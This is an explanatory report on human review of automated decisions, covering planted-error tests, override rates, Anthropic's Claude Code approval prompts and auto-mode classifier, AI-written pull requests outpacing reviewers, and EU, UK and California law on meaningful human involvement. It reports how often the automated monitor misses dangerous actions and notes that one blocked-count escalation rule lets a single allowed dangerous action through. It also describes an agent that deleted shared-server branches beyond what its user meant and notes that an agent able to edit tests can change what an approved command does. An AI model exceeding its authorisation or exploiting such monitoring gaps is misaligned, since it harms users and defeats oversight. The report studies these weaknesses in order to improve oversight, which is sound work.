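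Reviewers can also learn which kinds of errors are usually planted. Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes and found that they looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently planted targets. If a company plants only duplicate invoices, its reviewers will probably get better at finding duplicates, and its detection rate will rise even if they catch no more forged signatures. The company should vary the errors and report separately how reviewers do on kinds it has never planted before.

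The harm is greater if managers punish individuals for their scores. Suppose a company plants ten errors a year for each reviewer and disciplines anyone who catches fewer than eight. Luck would play a large part, as with the moderators' accuracy scores, and a reviewer with a true detection rate of 85% would have an 18% chance of falling short. Reviewers would learn to reject anything that might be a planted error, and real suppliers would wait longer for their money. When a reviewer scores low, the company should first check whether they had enough time, and extra training is a fairer response than discipline.

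Planted errors also take time from real cases, and some would affect people outside the organization. A fake payment request takes a reviewer four minutes, but a fake report of child abuse could delay an inquiry into a real one, and a hotline worker might phone a school or a relative about a child who doesn't exist. Organizations can avoid the worst of these effects by testing only the steps before anyone contacts the public, or by using closed cases in a separate exercise, though that is less realistic because people know they are taking a test.

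Reviewers should know that the organization plants errors, but not which items contain them. All 14 radiologists gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. A secret test might be slightly more accurate, but reviewers who discovered it would have good reason to distrust their employer.

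### Second reviews, time logs and outcomes

Planted errors can show only how reviewers handle problems that somebody thought of planting. Other checks use real cases and have different gaps.

| Check | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Detection of known errors | Detection of errors nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review | Disagreement on real items | Errors that both reviewers miss |
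| Time logs | Whether there was time to review | What the reviewer did with the time |
| Outcome audit | Harm after an approval | Most false rejections |

In a blind second review, someone decides a sample of items again without seeing the original decision. Suppose two reviewers check the same payments and each finds 40 bad ones, 32 of which are the same. The first reviewer found 32 of the second's 40, which suggests that she detects 80% of bad payments and that there are 50 in total. But this assumes that she is just as likely to catch the ones her colleague missed. If there were another 15 frauds too subtle for either of them, she caught 40 of 65, or 62%.

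Chen and Howe report that when one person misses a rare target, a second person tends to miss it too. Cervical laboratories that measure their accuracy by rescreening slides overestimate it for the same reason.

Time logs are best at exposing reviews that were too short to be real. If a doctor spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, the log is enough to show that she hasn't read the patient's file, without a planted error. Logs are much less useful for longer reviews, because a reviewer can leave a file open while she answers her messages. Requiring a minimum time doesn't reliably help either. Becker and colleagues note that making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory.

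An outcome audit checks what happened to approved items. According to The Star, about 8% of the women whom the VioGén system rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. A court review covered 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk.

These figures are more relevant than the 95% agreement rate, but they are hard to turn into a detection rate. A "low risk" score followed by harm isn't necessarily a mistake, since some harm will occur even in a group whose risk really is low. The 55 deaths are alarming, but judging the scores also requires knowing how many women the system placed at each level. Some women may not have reported further violence.

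Outcomes also arrive late, and mostly for one kind of decision. A bank seldom learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan, unless it approves a few of them as an experiment.

A company could combine these checks cheaply, using time logs to find reviewers who are rushing, a few planted errors a week to estimate the team's detection rate, and blind second reviews to find problems nobody thought to plant. Outcomes would eventually show whether the planted errors resembled the real ones.

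### When the override rate becomes a quota

A minimum override rate, meant to stop reviewers from approving everything, can force them to reject good payments. Suppose the careful team, which rejects 278 of every 10,000 payments, must now reject 5%, or 500. Only 20 of the payments it has been approving are bad, so at least 202 of the 222 extra rejections will be mistakes. If the company counts changes as overrides, reviewers could also meet the target by correcting spelling mistakes. A maximum override rate that was too low would, like the nursing-home coordinator's agreement target, force reviewers to approve work they should reject.

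A fixed target also becomes wrong when the work changes. If the AI agent improves and only 0.5% of its payments should be rejected, the careful team's override rate falls to about 1.4%, even though the team is just as careful as before. A manager who still expected 2.8% would be asking for 133 more rejections per 10,000 payments, when only five bad payments were getting through.

An override rate is more useful as a reason to investigate. A reviewer as good as the careful team would reject about 28 payments in 1,000, so one who rejects none is almost certainly approving some she should reject, unless her cases are much easier. Her manager should find out how many payments she handles, whether she can see the supplier's records, and what happened the last time she rejected a payment.

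## Human approval of AI agents' actions

The AI company Anthropic has published an override rate and a planted-error test for people who approve an AI agent's actions. The agent is Claude Code, which writes software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before most actions that could change something.

### What the developer sees

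A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer has four options:

- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions;
- no.

Three of the four options approve the command, and two of those also prevent later prompts. Refusing takes more effort because selecting "no" alone stops the agent, so the developer has to type a comment if she wants it to continue.

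Developers may make dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At 20 seconds each, reading 200 prompts would take a developer about 67 minutes a day.

Choosing "Don't ask again" saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. Even a narrow rule, such as one allowing `npm test`, can permit a lot, because an agent that can edit the tests can change what the command does. Many rules are much broader. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

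*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

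### Reading a 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Like the payment teams' override rates, the approval rate alone can't distinguish the two. If 1% of prompts should be rejected, a developer who reads every command and makes no mistakes will still approve 99%.

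The rejected plans don't settle the question either. A developer may reject a plan because she wants a different design, and telling the agent what to change is an ordinary part of planning. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't started the work. But the 39% does show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said so.

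Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

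Production pressure may explain some repeated approvals of AI agents' actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

### The test with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

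The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
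|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added very little, because they caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

Luck is unlikely to explain the low detection rate, because the sample was large. How well the rate applies to developers at work is less certain. The testers had none of their own files at stake and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

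The fall from 17% to 5% fits the low-prevalence effect, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has little reason to expect a dangerous one. But testers who click without reading get through more prompts, so the people tested late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the timing at random.

The experiment also had no quota, deadline or workload that varied between testers. Testers approved dangerous commands, but the experiment can't show how many more they would have caught with half as many prompts or no pressure to finish.

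There is also no false-rejection rate for either the testers or auto mode. Anthropic had measured false rejections separately for an earlier version, using its employees' real work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

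Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the experiment with human testers. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026). *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks in which it was unclear how much the user had authorized. The check missed considerably more than 17%, partly because it did not examine some file edits.

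Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Doubling the output of 802 developers

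Approving each command is only the first checkpoint. When the agent has finished, the developer usually opens a pull request, a proposal to add the new code to the shared program. A colleague traditionally reviews the code before anyone merges it. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which also need review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double productivity within 12 months by using AI. Productivity was measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

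The company reached its target. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to the AI tools. The mandate was not a controlled experiment, and the change when it was announced was small. Most of the gain came as each developer used the tools more.

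The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

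Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to have:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The increase may be no real gain, like the payment team's cut in review time to 90 seconds, though a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change closely and found nothing to say.

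Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code. After adjusting for size, pull requests labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in its sample merged faster than people's on average, possibly because the tasks were smaller. Without controls like those He and colleagues used, a difference in merging speed may reflect the kind of work people give agents.

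The company relieved the review bottleneck mainly by sending fewer changes to human reviewers. Late in the study, it began letting AI review and automatic approval handle some changes without a person. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the growth began, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than about 73 in 2026.

### What flat revert rates leave out

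He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which the researchers consider essentially flat. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after their AI-written code was merged than expected given how busy they were.

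Two possible explanations would each be good news for the company. Automated reviewers may have caught the problems people used to catch, or the human reviews the company dropped may never have prevented many reverts.

But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer problems. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to understand may never cause a revert. The study had no outage or defect records that could reveal these problems.

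A constant failure rate also hides growth in the number of failures. If 1% of 1,000 monthly changes cause an outage, customers experience 10 outages a month. At 3,100 changes, the same rate produces 31.

The company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects, so most other companies would probably gain less. Its choice of target is easier to imagine at other companies. It counted merged pull requests but set no target for how many a person should read, so its main measure improved as human review declined.

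### Extra sign-off without extra time

Some organizations have responded to AI-written code by requiring more approval. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported requiring additional human review for high-risk changes. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code.

The survey included no question about whether anyone had given reviewers more time for these extra checks, and public evidence that organizations did so in 2026 is hard to find. At the company He and colleagues studied, more developers acted as reviewers, but they were under the same pressure to double their output. Requiring a signature in these conditions could produce more silent approvals.

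Open-source projects have similar trouble. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests made by a human working with AI without first giving them an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that the rate of comments was far lower for automated accounts.

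### Ways to match agents to reviewers

An organization can reduce the number of decisions reviewers make by asking them to approve a whole plan instead of each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a coding agent that stops for approval of its plan and again at the pull request. A developer can give each decision more attention when there are two than when there are 200. A plan also shows the intended result, which reviewers can't see from single commands. This matters because several permitted actions can together produce a forbidden result.

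The developer gives up control over how the agent carries out the plan. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code). The agent began deleting copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Someone could have read that plan carefully before approving it and still missed the danger. The final pull request would not necessarily reveal the deletion either, because deleting something on a server does not show up in the new code.

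Automated screening keeps a check on each action but replaces the person who made it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* shows that auto mode is now the starting setting for new terminal sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. As Anthropic first built it, the check works as follows:

1. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check.
2. A fast filter examines other actions and flags anything doubtful.
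3. A slower check re-examines the flagged actions and blocks those it judges dangerous.
4. The agent learns why its action was blocked and looks for a safer method.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer has to step in.

The second check reduced false rejections but increased false approvals. The share of harmless actions it blocked fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, so an agent taking 1,000 harmless actions would have 4 blocked instead of 85. But the share of dangerous actions it let through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The pressure to keep work moving remains when software does the reviewing, because somebody still has to decide how often it may interrupt.

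Anthropic warned that this earlier version was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems. The escalation rule also depends on the number of blocked actions, not how serious each action is, so a single dangerous action that the check allows never reaches a person. An organization can reduce this risk by always requiring human approval for certain steps. Anthropic's documentation explains how to do this for pull requests and pushes, which send code to a shared server.

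A team can base its limit on agent output on how much time its developers have for reviews. Suppose ten developers can each spend 90 minutes a day on reviews, a careful review takes 30 minutes, and the team plans to use 80% of the available time. They can review 24 pull requests a day. If agents open 60 a day, the backlog will grow by 36 a day, so the team could stop agents from opening new ones while the queue is full.

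Limiting the number of pull requests gives up much of the output that the company bought the agents to produce. It also encourages larger pull requests. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 even without a limit, so any limit should be set in review minutes instead.

Bodkin and colleagues propose limiting AI research work to what the people responsible for it can understand. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask them to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release. The prospect of an audit might make people read what their agents produce, but the proposal is untested, and auditors would see only a sample.

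Hiring reviewers preserves the output and the human check, but uses some of the labor the agents save. The team in the example would need 25 developers, each reviewing for 90 minutes a day, to handle all 60 pull requests. These developers would need to know the code well, and such people are expensive and slow to train.

Adding reviewers would help much less with permission prompts than with other kinds of review. If each reviewer caught 17% of dangerous commands, the rate for testers early in a session, two working independently would catch 31% and five would catch 61%. Real teams would do worse because people tend to miss the same things. An organization with limited reviewer hours will probably get more by spending them on plans, pull requests and a few irreversible actions. One recommendation is to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to track the code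 that people no longer read.

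## The legal test of authority and competence

A software company can decide how much of its agents' code a person reads, but it has less freedom over human review when software makes decisions about people. European data protection law treats a decision as automated if the person who approved it didn't really review it, so the quality of a review can matter in court.

The main rule is Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three conditions for it to apply:

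1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing".
3. It has a legal effect, such as cancelling a contract, or a similarly significant one, such as refusing an online credit application.

Article 22 can apply to a lender's software that refuses loans, but it does not apply to a finance team's approval of an AI agent's payments to other companies or a developer's approval of a pull request.

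### Why companies might want a token reviewer

A company may make decisions covered by Article 22 only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, explain their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

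Article 22 and these particular duties don't apply to a decision that a human really makes. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loans a day, and the lender pays a clerk to click "confirm" on each one. If those clicks counted as human decisions, the lender could avoid Article 22 by paying for 83 minutes of work a day, at five seconds per click.

### Where the wording comes from

The words "authority" and "competence" come from guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, not from Article 22 itself. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, quotes the passage, which requires human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and the person to have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant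 data, and routinely applying the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

The phrase "authority and competence" leaves out the time a reviewer has and what happens to her if she disagrees.

The guidelines do not bind courts. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave more detail in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It warned that a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether they need information the algorithm didn't use. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a very large amount as possible fraud, and a person quickly sees that somebody misplaced a comma.

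The regulator also gives an example of production pressure, in which an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often because the insurers want to pay fewer claims. The regulator uses this to show how an organization's interests can hinder meaningful intervention, even if the reviewers are competent and can formally approve any claim.

The draft guidance from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has separate sections on workload and authority. When the regulator announced the final version in July 2025, it warned that time constraints can affect the outcome of a decision (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The guidance is a practical aid and does not create new legal duties.

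### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. The team had not spoken to the drivers, and Uber had not explained what qualified the team's members to judge the cases.

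Uber lost this point because it lacked evidence, so a company that relies on human review should be able to prove what its reviewers do. The court did not have to decide how many minutes a review needs or how many cases one person can handle.

On the same day, the court ruled in a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. It ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions. Drivers need this kind of information to find out whether any person was involved in a decision.

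### When a credit score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023. A woman in Germany had been unable to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

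Otherwise, the law would have had a gap, because the bank could have said it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA could have said it hadn't refused anyone a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

This makes the override rate legally relevant, although it is a poor measure of care. Suppose a bank's staff see 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 970. The bank draws strongly on the score whether or not its staff read the files. The ruling set no percentage, and it left open whether careful review at the bank would take the score outside Article 22.

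The Dutch regulator recommends starting an evaluation by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an algorithm's result, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

### Rulings and a fine since 2025

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must put that claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer.

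In September 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered software that the national employment service had developed to score job seekers. Shoosmiths lists the controls that counted against treating the decisions as solely automated:

- training advisers to make an independent assessment;
- routine human scrutiny of the results;
- keeping records;
- discussing the outcome with the job seeker;
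- a right to independent review;
- moderation of decisions.

These safeguards are much better than a confirmation button. In Poland, by contrast, job seekers had no right to appeal their profiles. But the safeguards do not limit how many job seekers each adviser handles. An adviser with five minutes per person could follow her training less closely than one with half an hour.

A recent fine is a weaker guide to token review. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending and closing drivers' accounts and not telling drivers enough about this. The case covered events from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

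*Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, says the Dutch regulator fined Uber for the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator therefore didn't have to decide how much review would have been enough. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

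### The UK's new Article 22A

Article 22A of the UK GDPR puts the test into legislation by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The same reform relaxed the consequences of failing the test. UK organizations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test.

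The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on March 31, 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), a person should:

1. review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
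4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, results, limits and risks;
5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before the organization acts on it. Spot checks aren't enough. If a bank has someone review a random tenth of its automated loan refusals, the other nine-tenths are still solely automated. The bank can, however, use the sample to measure the software's errors, as cervical laboratories use rescreening to look for missed abnormalities.

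Spot checks can't replace human intervention after a decision either, because the affected person must be able to request that review herself. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives organizations up to a month to respond, or three if the request is complex, so a rejected job applicant could win her review after somebody else has started the job.

The consultation closed on May 29, and the ICO planned to publish final guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. As of early November 2026, the ICO does not appear to have published it. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

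The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents in October. It mentioned human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging way to control agents, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The responses will help shape the statutory code.

### The "red" job candidates

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, shows how one manager can pass the test for some candidates and fail it for others. Software sorts applicants into green, amber and red. The manager is trained to review every score and can open every applicant's answers. She concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates to be solely automated decisions.

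The manager has the same authority and competence for every candidate, but she gives some more attention than others. Suppose 600 people apply, and the software marks 60 green, 140 amber and 400 red. A careful review takes five minutes, so reviewing everyone would take 50 hours. The manager has ten hours, which is enough for 120 people. If she reviews all the green applications and 60 of the amber ones, she rejects the other 480 on little more than their scores.

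The employer could instead admit that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. If 5% of the 480 asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the manager would need six extra hours instead of 40. The reform therefore gives UK employers less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. But a good candidate who doesn't ask for a review won't get one, and the Cigna case suggests that many people won't ask.

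Most employers the ICO dealt with thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated. The ICO doesn't give a rate, and these employers may not be typical. Zinc, a background-checking company, surveyed 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals, and 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

These findings make reassuring surveys harder to trust, because the hiring manager could honestly say that she checks results. In research cited by the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its results, and 67% reported significant checking.

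### What the ICO's auditors ask about

The ICO's audit toolkit comes closer to the conditions a reviewer needs. Under the ICO's *Human review*, organizations should:

- give reviewers a manageable caseload, with enough resources for them to spend appropriate time on each task;
- log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why;
- make reviewers independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this;
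- give reviewers adequate training and make sure they are qualified.

"Mystery shopping", the ICO's version of planted errors, is only an option, whereas the other items are ways to meet its expectations.

An auditor could apply the staffing formula to the hiring manager's 600 candidates and see that ten hours is not enough. But the toolkit doesn't define "manageable", so an organization could choose a caseload first and call it manageable afterwards. An override log is also incomplete, because it records each time a reviewer disagreed but not how long she spent on the decisions she approved.

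The toolkit recommends having a way to re-examine or overturn reviewers' decisions in case a reviewer makes bad ones. As with appeals against refusals, the person who overturns a decision should be outside production.

### The EU AI Act and California's rules

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its results and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the "necessary support".

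"Necessary support" might include enough colleagues, but the Act doesn't define it that way. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another biometric feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act doesn't limit how many matches those two people check in a day.

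An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

California's privacy regulator wrote a similar test into its rules on automated decision technology, which impose duties on businesses from January 1, 2027. Human involvement requires a reviewer who:

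- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- reviews the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If nobody meets these conditions and the decision is about something important, such as a job, a loan or housing, the business must notify people beforehand and explain the decision if they ask. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. The second condition should exclude a reviewer who only clicks "confirm", but it doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs.

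| Text | Time to review | Enough staff | Competence | Authority | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK Article 22A | No | No | No, only "meaningful" | No, only "meaningful" | No |
| ICO's five draft criteria | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ICO's audit toolkit | "Appropriate time" | "Sufficient resource" | Yes | Yes | Independence only |
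| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | "Necessary support" | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's rules | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act. This protection could help a reviewer who reports an illegal practice, but not necessarily one who rejects the system's result. The Platform Work Directive remains the exception, because it covers both staffing and reprisals.

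### Could an overloaded reviewer pass?

Suppose a lender's software proposes refusing loans. The reviewer is a trained underwriter who can reverse any refusal, and she has six hours a day for reviews. A careful review takes six minutes.

The reviewer should pass the test if she gets 60 proposed refusals a day, because she has enough time to check them. If she gets 720, she has 30 seconds for each. She still has authority and competence, but she can't read the applicants' documents in that time. Her approvals should then count as token review, because she can't consider the relevant data, which the ICO's draft and the European guidelines expect her to do.

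A reviewer who must check 120 refusals a day is a difficult case. She has three minutes for each, which is enough to open the file and read the main documents but not to phone an applicant about an odd figure. A court could reasonably find that she was meaningfully involved, even though she misses errors she would have caught in six minutes. The law distinguishes human decisions from automated ones, and a decision can count as human even if it was hurried.

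An organization is more likely to get away with 30-second reviews than the legal test suggests. The applicant sees only the refusal and doesn't know how many other cases the underwriter handled that day. The GDPR requires organizations to be able to demonstrate compliance, as Uber found, but somebody has to challenge them first. An investigator who asks only for job descriptions, training records and the override log could miss the problem. The number of cases per reviewer and the time spent on each would reveal it quickly, as they did at Cigna.

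Pressure to agree can also undermine a reviewer's authority. Suppose the underwriter has six minutes for each refusal but gets a poor rating if she reverses more than 5% of them. She is formally allowed to reverse any refusal, but once she reaches 5%, another reversal would earn her a poor rating. A court could therefore find that she lacks the "discretion and authority" in the ICO's draft. That argument seems sound, but it needs evidence of how her employer rates her, and none of the rulings described here depended on such a target.

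### Compensation when a checkpoint fails

When a decision fails the test for human involvement, a person can claim compensation under the EU or UK GDPR only if a violation caused damage. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a violation alone is not enough, although the damage doesn't have to be serious. Shoosmiths adds that in the UK a violation can also lead to a claim for breach of statutory duty.

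Suppose a platform illegally suspends a driver after a token review, and he loses €1,800 in earnings. The platform could argue that a careful reviewer would have suspended him too. If the platform's own tests with planted errors showed that reviewers with enough time catch 80% of similar mistakes, the driver could answer that a careful review would probably have prevented his suspension.

#### What courts have decided about negligence

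English courts have held employers liable for careless reviewers. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women developed cervical cancer after screeners passed their smears as negative. The health authority was responsible for its screeners' mistakes, and the Court of Appeal upheld the finding that the screeners had been negligent, because a competent screener would have passed those slides only if completely confident that they were normal.

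An organization can also be negligent because it runs an inadequate system. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, reported in 1993, a woman who had given birth to the first of twins waited more than an hour for a suitably senior doctor to deliver the second. The second twin was left severely disabled. The hospital was spread over two sites, and the health authority was liable for failing to get a doctor to her in time. A claimant could use this reasoning against an organization that knowingly has too few reviewers, although the case concerned medical treatment rather than the approval of a computer's decision.

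A California appeal court considered cost-cutting reviews in *Wickline v. State* (1986). A doctor working for the state's public health insurance program had approved four extra days in hospital for a patient whose surgeon had asked for eight. The patient later lost her leg. The court found the state not liable because her own doctors had discharged her without objecting. It added that insurers can be responsible when a badly designed cost-control process leads to a harmful decision. The court did not need that remark to decide the case, so later courts don't have to follow it.

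None of these cases settles whether it is negligent to give someone too little time to review an AI's decisions, and no reported ruling seems to address the question directly.

#### Product liability and proposals for reform

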